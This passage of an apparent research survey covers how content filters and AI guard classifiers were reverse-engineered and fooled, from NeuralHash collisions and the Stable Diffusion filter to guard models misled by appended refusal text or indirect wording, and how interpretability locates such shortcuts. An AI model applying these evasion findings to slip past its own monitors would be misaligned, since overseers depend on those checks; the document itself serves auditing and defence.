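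It is harder to tell whether the chat companies reacted to outsiders reading their keyword lists. Microsoft, which owned Skype, replaced TOM as its Chinese partner in November 2013, and researchers at the University of New Mexico found no added censorship or surveillance in the new version. Firstpost reported that Microsoft declined to comment on an advocacy group's similar finding. YY seems to have continued filtering as before, since *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) still cites its regularly updated keyword files as an example of filtering inside an app.

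The people evading these filters wanted to discuss banned subjects, and they didn't need to see the lists to get around them. The lists that Crandall and colleagues decrypted include many terms that users had coined to avoid the original ones. Users had evidently found by trial and error that the new terms got through, and the operators had noticed and blocked them before any researcher published a list.

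### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, supplied by child-protection agencies. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint. This fingerprint was supposed to stay the same after light edits to the photo, whereas an ordinary file checksum changes completely if one pixel changes.

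Apple planned to launch the system with iOS 15, but the network was already on phones running iOS 14.3. On 18 August, GitHub user AsuharietYgvar published a working reconstruction. Within hours, someone else had produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same fingerprint. In early tests, the fingerprint survived some routine edits but not others. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) collects the reports that followed the reconstruction.

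In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) expected people to make innocent pictures that matched prohibited ones. He complained that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people might attack the system as a whole.

Collisions also occur by accident. The computer-vision company Roboflow found two pairs of different pictures that happened to have identical fingerprints. If NeuralHash assigned its 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible fingerprints at random, the chance of any collision among 100 million pictures would be about one in 16 trillion. Real pictures collide far more often because the network is built to give similar pictures the same fingerprint, and it sometimes treats different pictures as similar.

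To allow for accidental matches, Apple planned to have staff review an account only after about 30 matches. It reported three false matches when it compared 100 million pictures with the database. At that rate, somebody with 100,000 photos should expect 0.003 false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is far below the one in a trillion that Apple quoted. But they may not be independent, because 30 nearly identical photos of one scene could all match by accident, and an attacker could design 30 pictures to match.

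Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) adds that an attacker would also need the agencies' fingerprints and have to get past human reviewers. It quotes the researcher Nicholas Weaver, who thought that people could at most use false matches to annoy those reviewers until Apple filtered out the junk. This is a good answer to the fear that innocent people could be framed, but it is less reassuring about missed images, because someone trying to hide a prohibited picture wouldn't need the fingerprints or have to fool a reviewer.

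Outsiders had to inspect the internals because the system had not launched and could not be queried. Even after launch, under Apple's design, the phone would not have received the match result for a picture. Many critics worried that the database might contain images other than abuse images, and inspecting the published network could not show whether it would.

Apple had the network first, so it could have searched for collisions before anyone else. After the extraction, critics and potential attackers got access to the network on the same day, but the scanning system was not running yet. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The collisions were probably not the main reason, since privacy groups had objected to any scanning of people's photos before anyone extracted the network.

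### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with a filter that blacked out explicit pictures. The filter's code was public but undocumented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it did.

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP so that the embedding of a picture is close to the embedding of a caption that describes it. The filter's developers chose 17 phrases for things that they wanted to block and stored the embedding of each one. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, the filter computes the picture's embedding *u* and compares it with each stored embedding *v*:

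similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter blocks the picture if its similarity to any of the 17 concepts exceeds that concept's threshold.

There are also three "special care" concepts. If a picture resembles one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. Suppose that a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.19. The picture normally passes. If it also resembles a special care concept, the threshold might fall to 0.18, and the filter would block it. (The numbers are invented.)

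All of this could be read from the code except the concepts themselves, which were the most important part. The developers had published the concepts' embeddings but not the phrases, and a phrase can't be read directly from its embedding. But CLIP was public, so Rando and colleagues could compute embeddings for a large vocabulary of likely words and look for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned that a plain list of the concepts was already in another public repository, and it confirmed their results.

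All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special care concepts all described children. None concerned violence or gore. Adjusting the thresholds would not be a sensible way to close this gap, because the filter compares a violent picture only with sexual concepts. The stricter treatment of pictures of children did not apply to violence against them either.

Queries had already exposed the gap when Rando and colleagues asked for violent pictures and the filter blocked none of them. People seeking such pictures could easily have discovered it before the researchers did, just by asking for one. The stored concepts explained why the gap existed. The unblocked pictures alone might have meant that the filter detected violence badly, but the list of concepts showed that its developers had not set it up to detect violence.

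The filter was also unreliable on the material it did cover. In one test, it let through about half of the sexual images. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Queries alone could establish this difference, but finding its cause required inspecting the internals, which showed that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the filter's stored concepts.

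The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the phrases to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues accept that this was a reasonable concern but think the harm of hiding the phrases outweighed it, because people building applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence. Some had asked what the concepts were, and the developers had not directed them to the plain list.

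### Meta's Prompt-Guard

Prompt-Guard is a small open classifier that Meta released in 2024 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Meta fine-tuned it from mDeBERTa, a Microsoft text model. Prompt-Guard's weights are far harder to interpret than a list of 17 concepts. Researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence compared the model's weights before and after Meta's training. SC Media reported that this led them to a weakness in how the model detects attacks.

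According to SC Media, Meta acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. It has since released a successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. But Meta still distributes the original, *Prompt Guard 86M*, and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The original's Hugging Face page, last modified in November 2025, shows about 4.5 million downloads.

Testers could in principle have found the weakness by querying the classifier, since anyone can run it on as many inputs as they like. But they would have had to think of the right kind of input, whereas the researchers learned where to look from the weights. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of someone finding an exploitable gap by reading a trained classifier's weights. Attackers could have done the same work, because both sets of weights were public. It is unknown whether any of them found the gap first.

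### Should operators keep their filters secret?

Rando and colleagues defend openness with the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should remain secure even when its opponents know how it works. They want developers to document their safeguards, publish known failures and appoint somebody to receive reports of new ones.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would move a classifier's score the most. Understanding a model's computations well enough could even provide evidence that a failure is absent, although Casper and colleagues accept that doing this thoroughly for large models is an unsolved problem.

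While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. TOM-Skype's surveillance lists are a counterexample because they had no output that a tester could observe.

A more serious objection is that attackers can do everything with published weights that auditors can. The operator of a hosted classifier can limit queries and ban accounts that keep probing it, but attackers can test a published classifier on their own computers until an attack works, and the operator never learns that they tried. Meta warns in the model card for *Prompt Guard 86M* that attackers may use the open release to construct attacks on the classifier. Attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the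 most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed using an open model.

Kerckhoffs's rule is a poor fit for classifiers. A cipher can stay secure after publication because its users keep a separate key secret and can replace it quickly. A classifier usually has no such key, and its weights and threshold determine every verdict, so publishing them leaves nothing secret. A keyword list is the extreme case, because anyone who reads it knows that whatever isn't listed gets through. A classifier can therefore stay effective after disclosure only if it has few failures worth finding, and none of these four filters came close to that.

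An operator can realistically hope to keep a filter secret if it runs on the operator's own servers, but not if it is sent to users. TOM-Skype's operator encrypted its lists and Stable Diffusion's developers withheld their phrases, but both had released everything needed to recover them. Apple had put NeuralHash on customers' phones months before announcing what it was for. WeChat's list has stayed much more secret because it never leaves the company's servers, and Citizen Lab has recovered only samples of it.

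Even when secrecy works, it may keep information from the wrong people. In the best example, Stable Diffusion, hiding the phrases did nothing to stop people who wanted violent pictures, but it left application developers unaware of the gap. The strongest case for secrecy is Prompt-Guard, because attackers could study the model in private and any fix would not reach old copies. But if Meta had withheld the weights, Robust Intelligence could not have made its comparison, and attackers might still have found the weakness by sending queries.

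Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Neither option would require the developer to publish anything. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, as a precedent for on-site work. The interface would be difficult to design because some of the internal values an auditor might request could be used to reconstruct the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk of such leaks as one advantage of black-box access.

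None of the four cases tests this compromise, because anyone could obtain the files. They do suggest that admitting only vetted auditors might exclude people who would find problems. Nobody appointed the people who found the problems in these cases, and the one who extracted NeuralHash was known only by a username, so vetting would probably have kept that person out.

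## Experiments on guard models: training data, shortcuts and internal components

Robust Intelligence found Prompt-Guard's weakness by comparing the model's weights before and after Meta's training. This method requires an earlier version of the model, and it shows where training changed the weights but not how the model classifies an input. To study that, researchers run the classifier, alter something inside it and measure how the score changes.

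Most guard models are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and neurons, which process each token's information separately. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total, and the classifier computes its score from the final total. BERT, a small text model that many classifiers use, has 144 attention heads, while Llama Guard 2 has 1,024.

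### Activation patching

Suppose that a classifier flags any text that scores above 0. A harmful text scores 3.0. Somebody alters the text without making it less harmful, and the new version scores −1.0, so the classifier lets it through. An auditor can test whether a particular component is responsible in three runs:

1. Run the classifier on the original text and save every component's activations. The score is 3.0.
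2. Run it on the altered text. The score is −1.0.
3. Run it on the altered text again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the first run. Every later component recalculates its output from the new values. The score is now 2.0.

The alteration lowered the score by 4.0, and restoring one component brought back 3.0 of that, so the component accounts for 75% of the gap. In general,

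share of the gap = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score).

The auditor repeats the third run for each component. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because two components that carry the same information can each recover most of the gap. The reverse experiment, which pastes activations from the altered run into the original one, can give a different result. If the score falls only from 3.0 to 2.6, other components can evidently maintain the verdict without this one, so it isn't necessary for the verdict even if it is enough to restore it.

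Testing every head in Llama Guard 2 takes 1,024 extra runs for each pair of texts, and there are far more neurons than heads. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains that attribution patching approximates the results with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how a tiny change in each activation would affect the output. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. This is often wrong, so auditors should check the top candidates with real patching.

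*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) applies a variant of patching to a shortcut that the researchers planted. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, but the model learned to rely on them. Its accuracy averaged 77% on the original reviews and fell by 33 percentage points when the researchers inserted the name associated with the opposite sentiment.

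Patching traced the effect to a few attention heads in the late layers. These heads picked out the name and pushed the score towards the associated label, using information about the name from the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues then copied only the activations along this route from runs with a misleading name into runs with a neutral one. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Although they were studying a small model and knew exactly which shortcut to look for, they did not identify the routes that carried the other 31% to 43% of the effect.

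### Ablation and learned masks

Ablation requires only one text, rather than the pair needed for patching. The auditor disables a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the classifier performs.

If a component never normally outputs zero, setting its output to zero gives the later layers unfamiliar input, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's job. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average on safe queries. It runs the same test on 300 control neurons, because disturbing almost any neuron has some effect. It also repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over when others stop working.

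Backup components are a serious problem when testing components one at a time. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one changes little, so both look unimportant. To see their importance, the auditor would have to disable both together, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to choose a set from 144 heads.

Auditors can use a learned mask to search for a whole set of components at once. Each component gets a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Training adjusts the gates, but not the network's own weights, to find the smallest set of components whose removal eliminates an unwanted behaviour without changing the rest of the classifier's behaviour. The auditor has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour, so this method can only locate flaws that somebody already knows about.

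### Important components without a clear meaning

These methods can show that a component affects the verdict without showing what it does. For example, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, ran about 30,000 prompts through a prompt-injection detector that the company Protect AI had released publicly. They gave each head a score that combined how far it pushed the output towards "injection" or "benign" with how much it contributed to the running total.

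A few attention heads, mostly in the last two layers, had most of the influence on the classification. When the model made an error, the push towards the wrong label jumped in the final layers, towards "injection" in false positives and towards "benign" in misses. The most influential head, in the last layer, pushed strongly towards either label depending on the prompt, so an auditor couldn't reasonably call it an attack detector or a harmlessness detector.

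Bouger and colleagues then disabled the six heads that mattered most when the detector caught an attack. The detector caught 257 fewer attacks, out of roughly 10,000, and made 50 fewer false positives. Its F1 fell only from 0.912 to 0.898. The researchers suspect that other heads compensated, because the network is larger than its task requires. If so, disabling the heads understates how much the intact detector uses them.

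Single neurons are hard to interpret too, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders partly address this by re-expressing activations as a larger set of rarely active features that people can often interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), researchers made a chatbot resist jailbreaks by adjusting a small number of features, but found it quite hard to explain the chatbot's behaviour from individual features.

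Features can still be useful. *NExT-Guard* (2026) builds a filter from features inside Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, to screen text as a chatbot writes it, although this is not an audit of Qwen3Guard. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses features to look for shortcuts in activation-based classifiers.

### How refusals came to mean "harmless"

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, the most complete audit of guard models so far, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) first counted the training labels in WildGuardMix and GR-Train. These two data sets are widely used to train guards to judge a chatbot's responses. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful".

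WildGuardMix has no examples of responses that contain refusal language but still go on to provide harmful content. Its individual labels may all be correct, because a chatbot that refuses a request usually does no harm. Feng and colleagues attribute the missing examples to the way developers build such data sets. Developers often use safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, to write the harmless responses, and models without safety training to write the harmful ones.

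A guard trained on this data could score well by learning that refusal language means "harmless". Feng and colleagues therefore predicted that refusal language would mask harmful content. They tested this on nine guards by adding a short refusal to harmful responses and changing nothing else. They tried three refusals on each response and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three non-refusal sentences.

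WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, failed on 37.72% of the harmful responses, compared with 0.71% for the control sentences. It had caught only 67.38% of the harmful responses to begin with, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The table gives the results for all nine guards, and its last column shows the failure rate after the researchers disabled some internal components, as explained below.

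| Guard | Training data | Failures with a refusal added | Failures with a control sentence added | Failures with a refusal, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
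| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% | Not masked |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.93% | 3.55% | Not masked |

The pattern fits the training-data explanation. The guards trained on the two audited data sets were among the worst, while the two trained on Aegis2 data failed only slightly more often with refusals than with control sentences. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that go beyond plain refusals, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. But the guards also differ in size and design, so this comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference. A cleaner test would be to train the same guard separately on each kind of data.

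In this test, the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had failure rates only about two percentage points above their control rates. On a second test set, the failure rate varied with where the refusal appeared in the response, reaching 23.86% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 59.39% for WildGuard. The GuardReasoner models also failed often, which is consistent with Na's evidence that a reasoning guard's verdict is largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

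When Feng and colleagues tested parts of a refusal on WildGuard, complete refusals had more effect than partial ones, and a fragment that refused nothing had no effect, so the guards were not just reacting to a single word. They were also not simply misclassifying the whole response as a refusal. Five of the guards label refusals separately, and their harm verdicts often changed without a change in that label. When a refusal flipped Qwen3Guard 8B's harm verdict, its refusal label changed only 18.6% of the time.

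### Disabling the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues then used learned masks to find the responsible components in seven of the guards, leaving out the two that had hardly failed. For most guards, they collected 300 cases in which a refusal had flipped the verdict and 150 ordinary cases whose verdicts should stay the same. Training sorted every attention head and neuron into two groups. Running alone, the first group had to reproduce the verdicts that the researchers wanted to keep, and the second had to reproduce the flipped verdicts. A penalty kept the second group small. The researchers then permanently disabled the second group.

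The mean failure rate of the seven guards fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It fell by similar proportions on two other data sets, from 20.35% to 4.14% and from 17.00% to 4.00%. The masks also worked when the refusal appeared in parts of the response they were not trained on, which suggests that the same components are partly responsible for the failure wherever the refusal appears.

The masks covered between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components. In WildGuard, the mask disabled about five attention heads and 39,000 neurons. That is too many neurons to inspect by hand, and the study does not explain what they compute. Both kinds of component mattered. Masking only heads left WildGuard's failure rate at 16.01%. Masking only neurons eliminated the failures but cut its F1 on ordinary responses from 75.85 to 41.56 out of 100.

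Masking also made most of the guards more likely to flag text of any kind. Mean recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70% while mean F1 hardly changed, so false positives must have risen too. The increase was greatest for the smaller Llama Guard 3, whose published scores imply that its false positive rate on the test set roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%. Some of its apparent improvement may therefore come only from flagging more text. WildGuard's improvement is more convincing, because its false positive rate rose only from about 2% to 3% while its failure rate fell by 35 percentage points.

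Label counts suggested this flaw and ordinary queries confirmed it, so finding it did not depend on the internals. The researchers trained the masks on failures they had already collected. An attacker with the same data could have counted the same labels. Even for guards with undisclosed training data, an auditor could have tested for the flaw after getting the idea from guards whose data was available.

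Studying the components also produced a repair that doesn't require retraining the guard. It showed that the shortcut is partly separate from the ability to recognise real refusals, since the five guards that report refusals recognised 98.88% of them before masking and 96.89% after. An operator who had only label counts might have worried that removing the shortcut would destroy that ability.

### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

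Guards can also learn shortcuts from the style of harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from public test sets. The versions differed in how bluntly they stated the same aim, and language models and human annotators checked that the aim had not changed.

Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and 15%. Gemma 4, the Google chatbot that the guards were supposed to protect in the experiment, had the same weakness, answering 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. The guards were therefore least reliable on the kind of request that Gemma 4 was most likely to answer. Gemma 4 refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one, and the four guards that Karne tested let through between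 153 and 321 of these.

These results could mean that the guards treat bluntness as a sign of harm, or that a softer request contains less evidence of harm. To investigate, Karne used steering, which resembles patching but adds the same change to the activations for every input. Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions, then added it to the guard's activations on other indirect requests, all of which Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same, but the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

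The added difference might still have contained information about harm, because the requests used to calculate it were harmful. Karne therefore recalculated it from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests. Adding this new difference raised the flag rate to 96%, which is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne is rightly cautious about a single intervention on one guard. As in the refusal study, ordinary queries had already exposed the gap, and the internal experiment helped to explain it.

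Karne also tried to remove the shortcut by retraining Qwen3Guard, and tested it on new indirect requests that Gemma answers. The original guard caught 24% of these. Training on harmful requests in all three versions raised this to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%, because it had learned the opposite shortcut, to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests in all three versions to the training data, the guard caught 89% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones.

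The usual remedy for false positives is to train on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Karne trained the guard on a standard set of these prompts and on harmful requests in their original wording, it caught only 3.5% of harmful requests phrased indirectly. Most of the safe prompts were also indirect, so the guard had apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Karne concludes that any style that appears under only one label can become a shortcut. In WildGuardMix, the style of the refusals appears under only one label.

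Balancing the styles made the guard more likely to flag harmless prompts that contained an alarming word. It flagged 9% of them after retraining, compared with 0.4% before. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) found that guards rely too heavily on keywords, which is consistent with this result. Besides weakening a shortcut, training has to teach the guard the features that determine whether text is harmful.

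### Removing attention heads from toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested every attention head in turn, whereas the studies of refusals and bluntness started from a suspicion about what the guard had learned. They trained BERT and the similar model RoBERTa to detect toxic text, using either Jigsaw's collection of human comments or the mostly machine-written ToxiGen. They then used white-box access to make small changes to the test texts that reversed correct verdicts, and looked for heads whose removal restored the correct verdicts.

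Before the heads were removed, accuracy on the altered texts was close to zero. This overstates how vulnerable the classifiers were, because the researchers kept only the texts on which the alteration had worked. It worked on 32.6% of texts for the RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw data, and on 61% to 69% for the other three classifiers.

Disabling one head restored much of the lost accuracy (second column below). When the researchers chose the head using half of the altered texts and tested it on the other half, the results differed by less than one percentage point. The other columns compare disabling two heads with retraining the classifier on altered examples.

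| Classifier and data | Accuracy regained by disabling one head | Accuracy on altered text, two heads disabled | Accuracy on altered text, retrained | Change in ordinary accuracy, two heads disabled | Change in ordinary accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.5 points | 66.0% | 65.8% | −0.2 points | −6.1 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 70.4 points | 73.1% | 59.1% | −0.6 points | −10.9 points |
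| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.6 points | 29.1% | 45.3% | −1.0 point | +0.5 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 23.5 points | 29.8% | 58.9% | −0.7 points | +0.2 points |

On Jigsaw data, disabling heads looks like the better repair, since it is at least as effective as retraining and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. On ToxiGen, retraining is clearly better. Furniturewala and Zubiaga think this is because the Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on one head, while the ToxiGen classifiers distribute the computation across many.

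The Jigsaw result is much less impressive as protection against harmful text getting through. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so most of the successful alterations had made the classifier flag a harmless comment. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the proportion of toxic text. With two heads disabled, RoBERTa regained 87 percentage points of accuracy on altered text when 10% of it was toxic, but only 10 points when 90% was. These figures imply that disabling the heads corrected nearly all of the errors on harmless comments and almost none of the errors on toxic ones.

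The loss of accuracy on unaltered text fits the same pattern. It was 1.7 percentage points when 10% of that text was toxic and 36.9 points when 90% was. The researchers conclude that the heads they disabled in the Jigsaw classifiers specialise in detecting toxic text. Disabling them makes the classifier less likely to flag anything, which reduces false positives but would be a poor way to prevent misses. On ToxiGen, however, disabling heads also corrected some misses.

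The gains also varied by demographic group. For the BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw data, disabling two heads restored 49.7 percentage points of accuracy on altered comments about Black people and 57.5 points on those about white people. It restored 90 points for comments about Hindus and 100 points for those about people with intellectual disabilities, but each of those two groups had fewer than 30 examples. On ToxiGen, the gains were largest for text about Native Americans, at 40.6 points for BERT and 43.2 for RoBERTa. The smallest gain was 9.8 points, for text about Chinese people, and gains were also small for text about disabilities.

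Accuracy on the altered texts was near zero before the repair, so these differences mainly show how much the repair helped each group. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret them as evidence that some groups are more vulnerable to attack, but comparing vulnerability would require knowing how often the alterations succeeded for each group. An operator who adopted this repair would still have to check its effect on each group, because the average could be good even if one group gained very little.

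The researchers extended the experiment to Llama Guard 2, using the ToxiGen dataset. Their alterations reversed its verdict on about 80% of 2,000 texts. Disabling one of its 1,024 attention heads raised accuracy on altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. They did not measure how disabling the head affected accuracy on ordinary text, so it is unclear whether this would be a usable repair.

In Llama Guard 2, the ten attention heads that mattered most on ordinary text were all in the middle layers, while four of the five most vulnerable heads were in the first two layers. An auditor who studied the guard only on ordinary text would have concentrated on the wrong heads. Finding the vulnerable ones required altered texts that already fooled the guard.

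### From small classifiers to larger guards

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, comes closer to predicting failures from internals. It uses activation and attribution patching to study how text produced by an automated attack fooled four small classifiers from the BERT family.

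The researchers' independently generated attacks acted through the same small set of neurons, which were clear enough to interpret. The researchers used their interpretations to write new, readable test inputs designed to exploit the same weaknesses. These inputs also caused failures in NemoGuard, a family of safety monitors about ten times larger than the classifiers that contained these neurons.

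In the workshop study, automated attacks showed that the small classifiers could fail. Examining the neurons then revealed what the attacks had in common, which led to a successful prediction about other models. The refusal study also produced a successful prediction, but from training data. The workshop study still started from successful attacks, so it extended a known weakness instead of finding one from the internals alone.

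Patching takes much less compute on small models, so an auditor could use them to form hypotheses about a larger guard, then test the larger guard with queries. Attackers could do the same, perhaps even against guards whose weights are secret, although the NemoGuard result covers only one family of guards.

### Guards in service

Few studies have yet examined the components of guard models, and almost all of those described here date from 2025 or 2026. They used models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. None examined a classifier's components while it was screening live traffic for a commercial AI service. Companies may well use the guards that are widely available, but a deployed copy can have different weights, a different threshold or a different surrounding system.

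Changes to a guard's weights can matter a great deal. Operators sometimes fine-tune a guard, training it further on material from their own field. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions. They measured how often each guard refused harmful prompts and how well its activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They calculated the separation by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups.

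Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards, and its internal separation fell to zero. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, but its internal separation rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues argue that internal measures like these predict a guard's safety more reliably than measures of how far its activations have moved. But anyone who checked only the separation score would have missed WildGuard's drop in refusals.

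The behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for words that signal refusal. This is an odd way to assess models that label text, and it may explain why the unmodified WildGuard scored only 35%. The result for Granite Guardian is too large to dismiss on those grounds, since all of its outputs had become too unclear to classify. An operator could detect a failure that severe by sending the fine-tuned guard a few known harmful prompts, without examining its internals.

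## Experiments on activation probes: what classifiers built on a model's internals learn

An activation probe uses a chatbot's activations to produce verdicts, not just to explain them. Those activations are promising because a chatbot that can answer a request probably represents what the request is about. But a probe, like a guard model, learns from labelled examples, so it can also learn shortcuts.

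### From token scores to one verdict

For each token in a text, the protected model computes a list of activations, *x*. A linear probe has a learned weight for each activation, together written *w*, and one more learned number, *b*. The token's score is

score = sigmoid(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* · *x* is the weighted sum of the activations. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a total of −3 becomes about 0.05.

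The operator needs one verdict for the whole text. Some probes score only the last token, because attention heads may have copied information to it from all the earlier ones. Others score every token and combine the scores in one of three common ways:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of tokens.
- The moving average starts at 0. At each token, its new value is α times the token's score plus (1 − α) times the old value, where α is often 0.5. The highest value it reaches is the score for the text.
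- The maximum is the highest score of any single token.

Suppose harmless tokens score 0.05, harmful tokens score 0.95, and the operator flags any text that scores above 0.5. The table compares three invented texts. In the third, the probe wrongly gives one harmless token a score of 0.90.

| Text | Mean | Moving average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request of 25 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
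| Document of 1,000 tokens containing the same 20-token passage | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmless document of 1,000 tokens with one misread token | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The mean misses the harmful passage in the long document because 980 harmless tokens dilute it. The maximum catches the passage but also flags the harmless document. The moving average gets all three right, since one misread token isn't enough to lift it over the threshold.

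The maximum token score becomes less reliable as texts get longer. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in a million, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless document rises from 0.1% at 1,000 tokens to 63% at a million.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared two probes that they trained in the same way and that differed only in how they combined token scores. They did this work in 2025, before the company built a production cascade around a probe. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's compute. The moving-average probe did about as well as a classifier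 that needed 2%.

An auditor who knows that a probe averages activations across tokens can predict that it will miss short harmful passages in long documents, without sending any queries or interpreting any weights. This failure is unusually easy to find because it follows from one line of the design.

### Harmful content or its usual form?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes recognise harmful content or only the form that harmful requests usually take. They built probes on seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the last token. They trained each probe on one public set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and held out a fifth of the data for testing.

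The probes classified more than 98% of the held-back prompts correctly. The researchers then tested probes on data sets not used in training. Probes trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Using larger models did not help. The ForbiddenQuestions probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts.

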